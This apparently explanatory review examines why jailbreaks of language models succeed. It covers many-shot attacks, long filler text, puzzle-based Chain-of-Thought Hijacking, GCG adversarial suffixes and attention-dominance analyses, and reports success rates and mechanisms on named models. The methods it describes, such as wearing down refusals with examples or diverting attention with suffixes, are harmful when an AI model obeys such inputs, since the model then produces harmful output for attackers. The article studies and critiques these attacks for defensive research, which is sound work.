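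Another explanation treats the examples as evidence about which behaviour the model should adopt. In the account by Zhang and colleagues, the model has a safe mode and a harmful mode, and safety training makes the harmful mode improbable without eliminating it. If $\lambda$ is the initial probability of the harmful mode and each of $k$ examples contributes evidence $a$ on average, Bayes' rule gives

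$$P(\text{harmful mode}\mid k\text{ examples})=\sigma\left(\log\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}+ka\right),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

This is an S-shaped curve. With $\lambda$ at 0.1% and $a$ at 0.1 (again invented), the harmful mode has a probability of about 2% after 30 examples, 50% after 69 and 96% after 100. The rise looks sudden, even though every example adds the same amount of evidence.

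Under the power law, a defender who doubles $C$ multiplies the number of examples the attacker needs, whereas under the Bayesian formula, making the harmful mode ten times less likely initially only adds a fixed number of examples, about 23 with these values.

It is difficult to choose between the power law and the Bayesian account because the Bayesian account comes in several versions. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), later examples add less evidence than earlier ones, which makes the S-curve more gradual. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (2024) derives a different formula and reports that this formula predicts in-context learning at least as well as the alternatives, including on a many-shot jailbreaking dataset. The power law may therefore be only a good approximation over the range that Anil and colleagues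 measured. They found that a variant with an extra parameter fitted better when there were few examples.

The evidence for exactly two modes is weaker. Zhang and colleagues collected internal states from Qwen3-VL-8B under different sets of examples and found that two clusters described them better than one, three or four. But refusals and harmful answers are different kinds of text, so two clusters might appear even if the model doesn't weigh evidence as Bayes' rule requires.

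### Examples as implicit fine-tuning

Chen and colleagues propose that a prompt full of harmful examples has the same effect as briefly fine-tuning the model on them. Unlike fine-tuning, the prompt leaves the weights unchanged and affects only how the model processes that one input.

The first is an experiment in which Chen and colleagues put 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 harmful examples before a fixed harmful request and recorded the model's internal state at the last token. They projected these states onto two dimensions chosen to capture most of the variation among ordinary harmful and harmless prompts. With one example, the request lay among the harmful prompts, which the model refuses. Each increase in the number of examples moved it closer to the harmless prompts, and with 16 it lay among them. This happened in both Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

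The second step reinterprets attention as a change of weights. After attention, a transformer layer multiplies the result by a weight matrix $W$. Let $A(x)$ be the attention output for a request $x$ alone, and $A(c,x)$ the output when examples $c$ come first. In simplified form, one can always write

$$W\,A(c,x)=(W+\Delta W)\,A(x),\qquad \Delta W=\frac{W\left(A(c,x)-A(x)\right)A(x)^{T}}{\lVert A(x)\rVert^{2}}$$

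The left side, the original matrix applied to a request with examples, equals the right side, an altered matrix applied to the request alone. Chen and colleagues apply this equivalence one token at a time, so each token of the prompt appears to make a small update to the weights, as each training example does in fine-tuning.

The third step describes what such updates would do to the internal state. Let $Z(x)$ be the state for the request, $\theta$ the model's weights, and $L_i$ the loss on the $i$-th of $N$ harmful examples, meaning how unlikely the model finds its harmful answer. Fine-tuning changes the weights in the direction that reduces the losses, by a step of size $\eta$. If the step is small and $Z$ varies smoothly with the weights, then

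$$Z^{*}(x)\approx Z(x)-\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla_{\theta}Z(x)\,\nabla_{\theta}L_i$$

where $\nabla_{\theta}$ measures how a quantity changes with the weights. Each example contributes its own small shift, which would explain a steady drift.

The mathematics does not establish Chen and colleagues' claims that the expansion proves the direction of the shift and that a model under attack is "structurally isomorphic" to one fine-tuned on harmful data. The identity in the second step holds for any text, so a prompt full of cake recipes would also produce a $\Delta W$. It does not show that harmful examples move the weights in the direction that fine-tuning would. The third step gets that direction only by defining $Z^{*}(x)$ as the state after a step of fine-tuning. The expansion then shows only that a small step has an approximately linear effect, which is true of any smooth function.

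The formula also does not easily explain why hundreds of examples work better than a few. It divides by $N$, so it averages the examples' contributions instead of adding them. If the examples are similar, 200 of them produce about the same shift as two, unless the step size $\eta$ grows with their number. But then the step would be largest in the prompts where the attack works best, which undermines the assumption that the step is small. Chen and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations section that the account is an approximation and omits some details of the architecture and of safety training.

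That leaves the drift as the main evidence. It is suggestive, but projecting thousands of dimensions onto two discards most of what the model represents. The experiment as described also has no comparison with harmless examples, so it can't rule out that any series of questions and answers would move a request in the same direction. Nor is crossing to the harmless side enough to make a model comply. Qwen's states had crossed completely by 16 examples, yet the attack succeeded in only 22% of attempts with 32 examples.

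A more direct test would be to fine-tune a copy of the model on the same examples and check whether its internal states shift in the same direction, and by a similar amount, as they do under the prompt. Chen and colleagues base a defence on their account: placing a refusal example after the request. The defence's success would not settle whether their account is right, because the Bayesian account also predicts that refusals count as evidence for the safe mode.

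### A small-scale version with polynomials

A much simpler experiment reproduces the basic effect without language. Wilcoxson, Svendgård and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Regression as a Task for Understanding In-context Learning*, trained a small transformer on points from random polynomials of degree up to 11. Given several pairs of $x$ and $y$ from a new polynomial, the model learned to predict $y$ for another $x$. To imitate safety training, they then fine-tuned it to cap its answers at 0.5, heavily penalizing any answer above the cap. To imitate a jailbreak, they gave it a prompt of uncapped examples followed by an $x$ whose true $y$ was above 0.5. The more uncapped examples the prompt contained, the more likely the model was to exceed the cap.

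This suggests that examples can wear down a trained restriction even in a model with no concept of harm and no assistant persona. The result fits both explanations, since the uncapped examples could act like a little retraining or give the model evidence that the cap does not apply to this polynomial.

In the more informative reverse experiment, Wilcoxson and colleagues gave capped examples to a model that had never seen a cap in training. The model learned to cap its predictions, but could revert to uncapped values where there were few examples, such as at the edges of the range. This looks more like imitating nearby examples than learning a new rule, and it resembles how examples about discrimination failed to get models to comply with requests about deception.

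Wilcoxson and colleagues accept that the link to language models is only a parallel in behaviour. The jailbreak result may also have a simpler cause. It takes 12 points to determine a polynomial of degree 11, so with only a few examples the model may stay under the cap because it has too little data to predict the higher true value. Its errors on points below the cap would help to separate better estimation from a weakened restriction, because there a longer prompt can improve the estimate without breaking any restriction.

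## Does length alone weaken a model's safety training?

Most explanations of many-shot jailbreaking depend on what the model learns from the examples. But a prompt with hundreds of examples is also very long, and Du and colleagues found that length can lower a model's accuracy even when the added text is blank. If length alone also weakened refusals, an attacker would need no harmful examples, and a filter that screens for them would miss the attack. Several studies have tested this by filling prompts with harmless or meaningless text.

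### Examples, essays and placeholder text

In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested open models from the Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 families on prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. Each prompt contained an instruction, then examples or filler, then one of 50 harmful requests. To keep only clearly harmful requests, they dropped any that Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 or GPT-4o answered when given an ordinary instruction to be helpful and no examples.

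Kim and colleagues filled the middle of the prompt with harmful questions and answers, harmless ones, a mixture of the two, or a single pair repeated hundreds of times. In other tests they used essays or "lorem ipsum", a meaningless Latin-like placeholder text. On the Llama models, harmless questions and answers worked at least as well as harmful ones, and one repeated pair worked better than hundreds of different harmful pairs. On the Llama 3.1 models, even lorem ipsum worked better than harmful examples. Whether 128, 512 or 2,048 examples filled a given space, the success rate depended mainly on the number of tokens.

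Kim and colleagues conclude that context length is the main factor in these attacks, but success did not rise steadily with length. With questions and answers, success first peaked at 512 to 1,024 tokens, declined as the prompt grew, and rebounded near the maximum length. With essays, the first peak came between about 4,000 and 16,000 tokens.

The instruction at the start of the prompt limits what these results show. Kim and colleagues compared three instructions, using harmful examples as the filler. One was the ordinary instruction to be helpful, and the other two were jailbreaks that told the model to drop its restrictions. Under the ordinary instruction, the models largely resisted until the prompt was near its maximum length. The early peak and the decline appeared clearly only under the two jailbreak instructions. Kim and colleagues used one of these jailbreak instructions in all the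 later experiments, including those with harmless and meaningless filler. The experiments therefore show that meaningless text can help a jailbreak already in the prompt, not that length alone defeats safety training.

The decline in the middle range might even be dilution working in the defender's favour. The jailbreak instruction comes first, so its share of the attention should shrink as text accumulates after it. That would not explain the rebound, which is the best evidence in the study for an effect of length itself, because it also appeared under the ordinary instruction. But it appeared at the edge of what the models can process, where other abilities may be failing too. (For the Qwen models, Kim and colleagues also used a method that stretches the encoding of positions to allow longer inputs, and this may have contributed.)

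These results also conflict with those of Anil and colleagues, who found that the content of the examples made a large difference. Kim and colleagues suggest that the source of the examples might explain the conflict. Theirs came from public datasets, whereas those used by Anil and colleagues came from a model without safety training. If developers had already trained their models on the public examples, those examples would make a weak many-shot attack, and harmless text could more easily match their effect.

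A test of Llama-3.1-8B before its instruction training fits this explanation. Harmful examples made the attack more successful, but harmless ones did not. After instruction training, the model was more resistant to harmful examples and less resistant to harmless ones. Meta had reported training Llama 3.1 against many-shot jailbreaking, which would account for the increased resistance to harmful examples. Kim and colleagues suggest that harmless examples became more effective because a long series of answered questions makes the model more inclined to answer the next one, whatever it is. That is plausible for questions and answers, but it doesn't explain why essays work.

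### Harmless text on the topic of the request

Shah and colleagues used no jailbreak instruction. They put a harmful request first and followed it with harmless text on the same topic, which Shah and colleagues generated without including the answer to the request. On 80 requests from HarmBench, the attack success rate changed as follows:

| Model | Request alone | With long topical text |
|---|---|---|
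| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.7% | 58.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 23.7% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 23% | 29% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 58% | 54.5% |

The rise on Gemini is about five requests out of 80 and the fall on Mistral is about three, so a different set of requests might have reversed either change. The rises on Llama and Qwen are too large to dismiss this way.

Mistral refused less often as the text got longer, but it also gave fewer answers that the judge rated harmful. Longer text probably weakened both its refusals and its ability to answer. An attacker benefits only if the refusals weaken faster, as they did on Llama and Qwen.

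The request's position in the prompt also mattered. With about 20,000 tokens of text, moving the request from the start to the end steadily reduced both the success rate and the non-refusal rate on Llama. On Qwen, a request in the middle produced the fewest successes but also the fewest refusals, apparently because the model overlooked it, much as models overlook facts in the middle of a prompt. Shah and colleagues found that requests to a browser agent based on GPT-4o also worked better at the start of the prompt, both when made directly and when combined with several kinds of jailbreak.

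They recommend that software that handles long documents put the user's request at the end. This takes almost no effort and may help when the document and the request arrive separately. It does less against a user who writes the whole message, because that user can put the filler after the request.

Filler placed after the request cannot change how the model represents the request. It can work only by changing how much of the request, or which part of it, reaches the tokens just before the answer. When the request comes last, as in Kim and colleagues' prompts, the filler can also change how the model represents the request.

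### Conflicting results on irrelevant text

Shah and colleagues call context length itself a primary cause of the loss of safety. Their own control experiment makes this doubtful, since random web code of the same length had much less effect on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct than topical text did. Yet Kim and colleagues found that lorem ipsum worked well on the Llama 3.1 models. Both studies included the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, so a difference between models is unlikely to explain the conflicting results.

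The jailbreak instruction is probably the most important difference between the two studies. Kim and colleagues included it in every prompt that used meaningless filler, while Shah and colleagues did not use one. When Kim and colleagues used the ordinary instruction, even harmful examples mostly failed until the prompt approached 128,000 tokens, so it would not be surprising if 20,000 tokens of web code had little effect.

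The two studies also counted success differently. Kim and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge mainly whether the model had accepted or rejected the request. GPT-4o was right in about 96% of 500 test cases, but an answer that accepts a request but contains nothing useful could still count as a success. Shah and colleagues used the HarmBench classifier, which requires an answer that fulfils the request. Irrelevant text might therefore reduce refusals in both studies but raise the success rate only in Kim and colleagues' study.

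The position of the request is harder to reconcile with these results. Kim and colleagues put it last, where Shah and colleagues found their own attack least effective, so position alone would suggest the opposite result. Position may matter less when a jailbreak instruction has already weakened the model's refusals. Researchers would have to vary the instruction, the position and the type of filler in a single experiment with one judge to find out.

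### The LongSafety benchmark

The *LongSafety* benchmark, which is separate from the training set of the same name, has 1,543 cases, each with a harmful request and one or more real web documents on a related subject, averaging 5,424 words. The requests are to answer a question, write something new, list ideas, summarise, rewrite or play a role. Three copies of GPT-4o mini, each with a different task, judge the responses. Together they matched the correct labels in 92% of 500 test cases.

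All 16 models had lower safety rates with the document than without it, but the two rates are not directly comparable. With the document, a case counted as safe only if the model responded safely both when the request came before the document and when it came after. Without the document, a case needed only one safe response.

If the document had no effect and the two responses were independent, a model that is safe 73.7% of the time would give two safe responses roughly 54% of the time ($0.737^2$). Two responses to the same request usually agree more often than chance, so the stricter rule should explain at most about 19 percentage points of the drop.

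| Model | Request alone | Same rate squared | With document, safe both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 89.9% | 80.8% | 77.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0% | 88.4% | 76.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 76.9% | 59.1% | 51.6% |
| GPT-4o | 73.7% | 54.3% | 40.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 55.6% | 30.9% | 25.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.2% | 55.1% | 13.4% |

The stricter rule could account for most of Claude 3.5 Haiku's drop, but less than a third of Llama-3.1-8B's. Another weakness of the comparison is that nearly a quarter of the requests ask the model to summarise or rewrite something, and without the document there may be nothing to work on. A model can then seem safe because it can't do the task.

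Two smaller experiments in *LongSafety* avoid this problem by comparing different added texts. In one, the researchers paired 400 requests with random words, an unrelated document or the original document, all of the same length. All four models were least safe with the original document and about equally safe with the other two texts. The difference was large for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini but small for the two Llama 3.1 models, which supports Kim and colleagues on those models more than Shah and colleagues.

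In the other experiment, the researchers shortened documents of more than 8,000 words to various lengths, always keeping the most relevant paragraphs. The Llama models became steadily less safe as the text got longer. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini became much less safe with the first 500 words or so and changed little after that. Relevant text therefore seems to make the GPT models less safe almost regardless of its length, which matters more for the Llama models.

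A relevant document could also lower the safety rate without weakening the model's training. If it contains the requested details, the model only has to repeat them. Shah and colleagues ruled this out by omitting the answer from their filler, but the benchmark's documents come from web searches for terms such as "money laundering". All of the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates are of historical interest.

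### Refusals by agents

An agent is a model that works through a task in several steps by calling tools, such as a search engine or a program that posts messages. Its context grows as it works, so any effect of length would matter more than it would for a chatbot. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) added up to 200,000 tokens of text to tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark with harmful and harmless tasks and simulated tools. The researchers used the easiest version of each task, with detailed instructions and a hint about which tool to use first, so that failures would not come from poor planning. They measured how often the agent refused and scored its task completion from 0 to 1.

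Adding random tokens after the task changed the four models' refusal rates in different directions. GPT-4.1-nano refused about 5% of harmful tasks without added text and nearly 40% with 200,000 tokens. Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate started at about 80%. It fell to about 10% according to the paper's abstract, but only to half the original rate according to its main text. GPT-5 refused most harmful tasks at every length tested, up to 150,000 tokens. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused slightly less often with up to 50,000 tokens, then more often as the input approached the model's 128,000-token limit.

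These changes are weak evidence about safety without the task scores. Grok 4 Fast's score on harmless tasks fell sharply between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens and reached zero at 200,000, although its context window is 2 million tokens. It refused less often, but it could also no longer do the tasks. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%, and its score on harmful tasks fell to about a third of its original value. At 800,000 tokens, its refusal rate came back down while its scores continued to fall.

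Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training causes some of the refusals. Grok 4 Fast also refused some harmless tasks, which makes this more likely. A confused agent may say that it can't help, and a judge that reads only the words will count that as a refusal. In that case, the increase in GPT-4.1-nano's refusals would reflect a loss of ability rather than caution.

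The position and type of the added text also mattered here. For GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast, completion of harmful tasks fell faster when the text came after the task than when it came before. This is almost the reverse of Shah and colleagues' result, where text after the request helped the attacker. But a HarmBench request takes one answer, whereas an agent has to keep returning to its instructions over many steps, so distance from them will hurt it more. GPT-4.1-nano performed best when the added text was fiction, somewhat worse with encyclopedia articles on the topic, and worst with a list of other tasks, which gave it competing instructions.

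In a small share of cases, the agent also refused only after calling at least one tool, and for Grok 4 Fast this became relatively more common as the text got longer. A late refusal may still prevent the worst step, but by then the agent may have gathered information or contacted another service.

Shah and colleagues tested a long history of an agent's own steps, which is closer to what fills an agent's context in practice than random tokens or novels. In initial experiments, OpenAI's o3 refused a harmful task when asked directly but complied more often when the same request came within a long history. They give no rates, and besides being longer than a short prompt, such a history shows an assistant carrying out instructions throughout.

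### Long reasoning before a harmful answer

A reasoning model lengthens its own context as it writes out its steps. In a pilot study for *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, the researchers gave 100 harmful requests to s1-32B, an open reasoning model. It complied with 27% when they cut its reasoning to a short placeholder, 51% when it reasoned as usual, and 80% when the prompt encouraged unusually long reasoning. The last condition also changed the prompt's wording, so some of the increase may come from that change.

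The attack hides a harmful request at the end of a difficult but harmless puzzle, which the model may reason about for more than five minutes before it answers. On 100 HarmBench requests, the reported success rates were 99% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 94% on o4-mini, 100% on Grok 3 Mini and 94% on Claude 4 Sonnet. The attack also succeeded every time on four other reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1. All these models date from 2025, and the researchers told several developers about the attack before publishing, so the rates may be lower on current systems.

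Such high rates show that the attack works, but not that long reasoning is the reason. An automated procedure repeatedly revised each prompt based on the target model's previous answer, including whether it had refused and how long it had reasoned. The final prompts also disguise the request as part of a puzzle. Either the repeated revision or the disguise could produce a high success rate even if length had no effect.

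A test on GPT-5-mini comes closer to isolating the amount of reasoning. OpenAI lets users set the model's reasoning effort, and on 50 requests the attack succeeded in 72% of cases at minimal effort, 76% at low effort and 68% at high effort. These rates differ by only two to four requests. The success rate did not rise with effort, as it should have if more reasoning weakened refusals. However, the researchers note that the setting may not directly control how much reasoning the model writes.

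### Does the refusal signal fade?

The researchers looked for a mechanism in Qwen3-14B, an open reasoning model. They compared its average internal state on harmful prompts with its average state on harmless ones and called the difference the refusal direction. Removing this direction from the model's state raised the success rate of plain harmful requests from 11% to 91%. Adding it to the state when the model processed harmless requests reduced compliance from 94% to 1%. These results show that the direction has a causal role in refusal, at least in this model.

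They then measured how strongly the direction was present at the last token of the input:

$$R=\langle h_{\text{last}},v_{\text{refusal}}\rangle$$

Here $h_{\text{last}}$ is the internal state at that token and $v_{\text{refusal}}$ is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1. $R$ is large when the state points strongly towards refusal. The researchers put the same puzzle before harmful and harmless requests and cut the puzzle reasoning to six lengths between 1,000 and 47,000 tokens. As the reasoning got longer, $R$ fell for harmful requests, mostly in the later layers, but hardly changed for harmless ones.

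This is the best evidence in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* that length matters, because the puzzle stayed the same and only the amount of reasoning varied. Harmless requests may have had little refusal signal to lose, so their stability is a weak control. A control with equally long reasoning about the harmful request itself would show whether the loss depends on the reasoning being unrelated to the request.

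The researchers call the effect "refusal dilution" and attribute it to a shift of attention away from the harmful words. To measure the shift, they divided the attention on the harmful words in the prompt by the attention on the puzzle. This ratio fell as the reasoning grew from 1,000 to 4,000 tokens, especially in layers 15 to 35 of the model's 40.

Attention dilution in the strict sense cannot explain a fall in that ratio. Within one attention head, softmax divides every weight by the same total, so the total cancels:

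$$\frac{\sum_{t\in H}\alpha_t}{\sum_{t\in P}\alpha_t}=\frac{\sum_{t\in H}e^{s_t}}{\sum_{t\in P}e^{s_t}}$$

Here $H$ is the set of harmful tokens, $P$ the set of puzzle tokens, $\alpha_t$ the attention weight of token $t$ and $s_t$ its score. Adding thousands of tokens of reasoning makes every weight smaller but leaves the ratio unchanged. For the ratio to fall, the scores must change in favour of the puzzle. The keys of the prompt's tokens can't change, since the reasoning comes after them, but the current token's query and its distance from the prompt can. After long work on a puzzle, that query may well match the puzzle better than it matches the harmful request. The attack would then be partly a case of diversion, even though it uses a lot of text.

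Finally, the researchers switched off the attention heads whose ratio had fallen most with length. This lowered the refusal signal more than switching off randomly chosen heads did, and heads in layers 15 to 23 mattered more than those in deeper layers. The test shows that these heads support the refusal signal, but it doesn't show that the attack succeeds because they attend less to the harmful words. It also measured the signal rather than actual refusals. A stronger test would restore the heads' original attention during an attack and check whether the model refuses again.

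### Reasoning that improves robustness

In other experiments, models were harder to attack when they reasoned more. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI attacked o1-preview and o1-mini while varying how much computation the models spent on reasoning. In one set of tests, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore everything inside a marked section, which the attacker controlled. The attacker tried to make it give a particular wrong answer, for example by filling the section with examples of such answers. Longer attacks worked better, but at any given length the success rate approached zero as the model reasoned more.

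The same happened in most tests with instructions planted in a web page. Forty human attackers also had more trouble. They attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced, and needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest. The average was close to 16 at all three levels in between, so the improvement was not steady. Successful prompts from one level worked on other levels less often as reasoning increased, with a transfer rate of 36% at the lowest level and 19% at the highest.

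The exceptions involved the kind of request that safety training is meant to refuse. When an automated attacker could rephrase a harmful request freely, it succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity. The attacker often removed the obvious harmful intent, and answering the new version may not have broken the model's rules. In the arithmetic tests, by contrast, the prompt contained an explicit rule and the answer was either right or wrong. More reasoning gives a model more chances to apply a rule, but it helps less when the rule is unclear.

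These results are compatible with those on long puzzles. In the OpenAI tests, the extra reasoning was mostly about the task and its rules, whereas the puzzle attack is meant to use up the reasoning on something else. Yang and colleagues' finding that written reasoning can reinforce a refusal fits this explanation, since that reasoning was about the request. The number of reasoning tokens is therefore a poor guide to safety unless one also knows what the tokens are about.

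Zaremba and colleagues also tested an attack that makes the model reason less. Combined with 64 examples, it worked much better on o1-mini than on o1-preview. An operator could monitor for unusually short or unusually long reasoning, though hard but legitimate questions would also trigger alerts for long reasoning.

A later paper, *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025), proposes that extra reasoning helps most when the attacked input resembles the model's training data, so models that are already robust gain the most. When the researchers weakened the attack, bringing its inputs closer to the training data, less robust models benefited too. On this view, extra reasoning should help least with prompts unlike anything in safety training, such as a harmful request attached to a long puzzle.

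Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* that the benefit of more reasoning extends to smaller open models, including DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, but depends on keeping the reasoning hidden from the attacker. When attackers could access the intermediate steps, more reasoning consistently made the models less robust. Hiding the steps from users is not always enough, because attackers have ways to extract them and can also attack a model through the tools it calls while reasoning.

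## How can a short string take over a model's attention?

Filler draws attention away from other tokens only through its quantity. An adversarial suffix may be no longer than a sentence, so it adds very few terms to softmax's denominator. It can still take most of the attention, because softmax raises $e$ to the power of each score. Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens with equal scores and an attacker adds five more. If the new tokens have the same score as the rest, together they get less than 5% of the weight. If their scores are 4 higher, they get 73%.

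Srivastava and Panda (2026), in *Attention Is Where You Attack*, give the general rule. If a group of tokens had weight $w$ before the addition, its new weight is

$$w'=w\cdot\frac{Z}{Z+Z_{\text{added}}}$$

where $Z$ is the sum of $e^{\text{score}}$ over the original tokens and $Z_{\text{added}}$ is the same sum over the new ones. In the example, every original token keeps only 27% of its weight. (The rule assumes that the new tokens leave the other scores unchanged.) The attacker's difficulty is finding tokens that score this high at the right place in the model. Ordinary text rarely does, but an automatic search can find text that does.

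### Searching for a suffix

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), the search method on which many later suffix attacks build. The search does not aim at a particular harmful answer. It aims at an opening in which the model agrees to the request and restates it, and it tries to minimise

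$$\mathcal{L}=-\log P(\text{agreeing opening}\mid\text{request and suffix})$$

A harmful request has many possible answers, so requiring one exact answer would make the search needlessly hard. A model that starts by agreeing also tends to continue, which fits the evidence that safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens of a response. The opening restates the request because a suffix could otherwise make the model say "sure" to something else, such as a request for a joke.

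This search is difficult because an attacker can't change a token slightly, as they could a pixel's brightness, and trying every possible replacement at every position would take far too long. With white-box access, the attacker can calculate a gradient, which estimates how much each replacement would change $\mathcal{L}$. The estimate is unreliable when one token replaces another, so GCG uses it only to make a shortlist. It then runs the model on replacements from the shortlist, keeps the best one and repeats the process. $\mathcal{L}$ doesn't reward readable text, so the result usually looks like gibberish.

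Zou and colleagues made their suffix work more widely by looking for one that lowered the total loss across several requests and several models. Their attack produced harmful behaviour in 99 of 100 cases on Vicuna, an open model. Suffixes prepared on open models also succeeded in up to 84% of cases on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% on PaLM-2 and 2.1% on Claude. Zou and colleagues suggest that the GPT models may have been more vulnerable because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's outputs. All of these models are now long out of date. The researchers told the developers about the attack before publishing.

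The loss doesn't mention attention either. If successful suffixes turn out to dominate the model's attention, the search must have arrived at this indirectly.

### Cutting and restoring the path

Ben-Tov and colleagues studied about 1,200 GCG suffixes on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. The suffixes, including some intermediate versions, came from 300 searches, each aimed at a single request. Pairing each suffix with 741 harmful requests gave nearly 900,000 prompts. A classifier graded each response from 0 to 1, and grades of at least 0.65 counted as successes.

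Although each search targeted one request, most of the suffixes worked on more than 2% of all requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%. Ben-Tov and colleagues call the share of requests a suffix works on its universality.

To find out how the suffixes work, researchers used attention knockout on 1,000 successful attacks, blocking one path at a time. They set the attention scores between the suffix and a chosen group of later tokens to minus infinity in every layer, so those tokens could not get information directly from the suffix. The model almost always refused when they blocked the path to the template tokens just before the answer, but blocking the path to the answer's own tokens only occasionally stopped the attack.

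The suffix evidently does more than produce the agreeing opening, although the opening alone can be enough for some attacks. Ben-Tov and colleagues tested whether cutting the path stops attacks only because it prevents this opening. They forced the answer to begin with an agreeing word, or with neutral tokens such as spaces, and the attacks still failed almost every time when the path was cut. When they supplied the complete agreeing opening, cutting the path still made more than 60% of the attacks fail for most suffixes.

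The patching test works in the opposite direction. It paired 300 failed attacks with successful attacks on the same request. In each failed attack, it replaced the attention output at the template tokens with the output from the paired successful attack, and left the prompt unchanged. This turned most of the failures into successes. Extending the replacement to the first few tokens of the answer raised the success rate slightly further.

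Together, the tests show that the suffix's influence passes mainly through a few tokens, but not that the amount of influence matters. The knockout removes everything the suffix sends along the path, and the patch copies the whole attention output, including its direction, so neither test isolates the amount. A suffix could in principle succeed by sending a small but very specific signal.

### The dominance score

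To measure the amount, Ben-Tov and colleagues calculate how much each part of the prompt contributes to the attention output at the last template token. Let $y_i$ be the contribution of token $i$ in a given layer, which is roughly its value multiplied by its attention weight, added up over all the heads. Let $Y$ be the sum of all the contributions. The dominance score of a group of tokens $T$ is

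$$D_T=\frac{\left\langle\sum_{i\in T}y_i,\;Y\right\rangle}{\lVert Y\rVert^2}$$

The numerator multiplies the group's combined contribution by the total, $Y$, number by number, and adds up the results. It is large when the contribution is large and points in the same direction as $Y$. Dividing by the squared length of $Y$ makes the scores of all the tokens add up to 1.

Here is an invented example with contributions of only two numbers each:

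| Part of the prompt | Contribution | Product with the total | Dominance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix | (3, 1) | 14 | 0.70 |
| Request | (0, 1) | 2 | 0.10 |
| Everything else | (1, 0) | 4 | 0.20 |
| Total | (4, 2) | 20 | 1.00 |

The scores resemble percentages, but a contribution that points against the total gets a negative score, and another part can then score above 1.

The dominance score is more informative than an attention map like the one by Zhou and colleagues, because it accounts for value vectors as well as attention weights.

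On 30 harmful requests, Ben-Tov and colleagues compared GCG suffixes with five other kinds of added text of similar length: random text, irrelevant facts, style instructions, forceful instructions to begin with something harmless, and hand-written jailbreak instructions. Averaged over the upper half of the layers, the GCG suffixes contributed more than 1.5 times as much as the others. In one example, the request's influence faded after layer 7 and the suffix took over after layer 15. Because the other texts were about as long, length cannot explain the difference, which makes this a fairly clear case of diversion rather than overload.

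The hand-written jailbreak instructions did not reach the same dominance, so probably not every jailbreak needs extreme dominance. Nor does it guarantee success, since the scores of failed GCG suffixes varied widely and some were high.

### Suffixes that work on many requests

Ben-Tov and colleagues also asked whether dominance explains why some suffixes work on many requests and others on few. For each of 350 suffixes, they averaged the dominance score over a set of harmful requests and compared it with the suffix's universality. The two were most strongly related in layers 18 to 21 and unrelated in the earliest and latest layers. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.55 at layer 20. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, with 100 suffixes, it reached 0.62 at layer 21.

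The relationship also held when dominance was measured only in attacks that the model had refused. A high score is therefore not just a by-product of the model complying.

A correlation of 0.55 is moderate. Squaring it suggests that dominance accounts for about 30% of the variation in the ranking. If the data have a typical shape, the more dominant of two randomly chosen suffixes would also be the more universal one roughly 70% of the time. The most universal suffixes all had high dominance scores, but so did some less universal ones.

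Some of the remaining variation may come from what the suffix contributes, rather than how much. Ben-Tov and colleagues note that they studied only the size of the contribution, not the directions it strengthens or the parts of each layer outside attention. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) looks for features of the model's internal activations that make some suffixes transfer better than others.

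The correlation's reported 95% confidence interval of 0.47 to 0.62 is also too narrow, because many suffixes in the pool are intermediate versions from the same searches and so are not independent.

An experiment by Ben-Tov and colleagues gives better evidence that attention contributes to universality. They changed the search so that it also rewarded suffixes for drawing attention from the template tokens. Average universality rose from 11.2% to 20.9% on Gemma-2-2B and from 2.1% to 9.5% on Llama-3.1-8B. On Qwen2.5 it rose only from 35.1% to 38.6%, which is within the uncertainty of the two figures. The new search deliberately changed attention, though it may have changed other properties of the suffixes too. Ben-Tov and colleagues also reduced the attack's success with a defence that weakens the strongest contributions from the user's text.

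Most of this analysis, including the knockout, patching and dominance comparisons, used Gemma-2-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters. The correlation has been checked on only one other model, which is even smaller. Larger models may spread the decision to refuse over more tokens, particularly if they reason before they answer.

### Attention slipping

Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, study the same kind of attack by measuring how much attention the harmful request loses. They divide the last input token's attention to the request during an attack by its attention to the same request on its own. During GCG searches on Gemma-2-9B, the median ratio across the heads fell from about 0.8 to about 0.3. The suffix stayed the same length throughout, so dilution by added tokens cannot explain the fall. They found a similar decline in three other open models.

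Hu and colleagues also report this effect for AutoDAN, a method that searches for readable jailbreak text, and for many-shot jailbreaking with eight examples. These prompts had no intermediate versions between failure and success, so the researchers created some by replacing varying portions of the attack text with a placeholder. The more of the original text they kept, the more often the attack succeeded and the less attention the request got.

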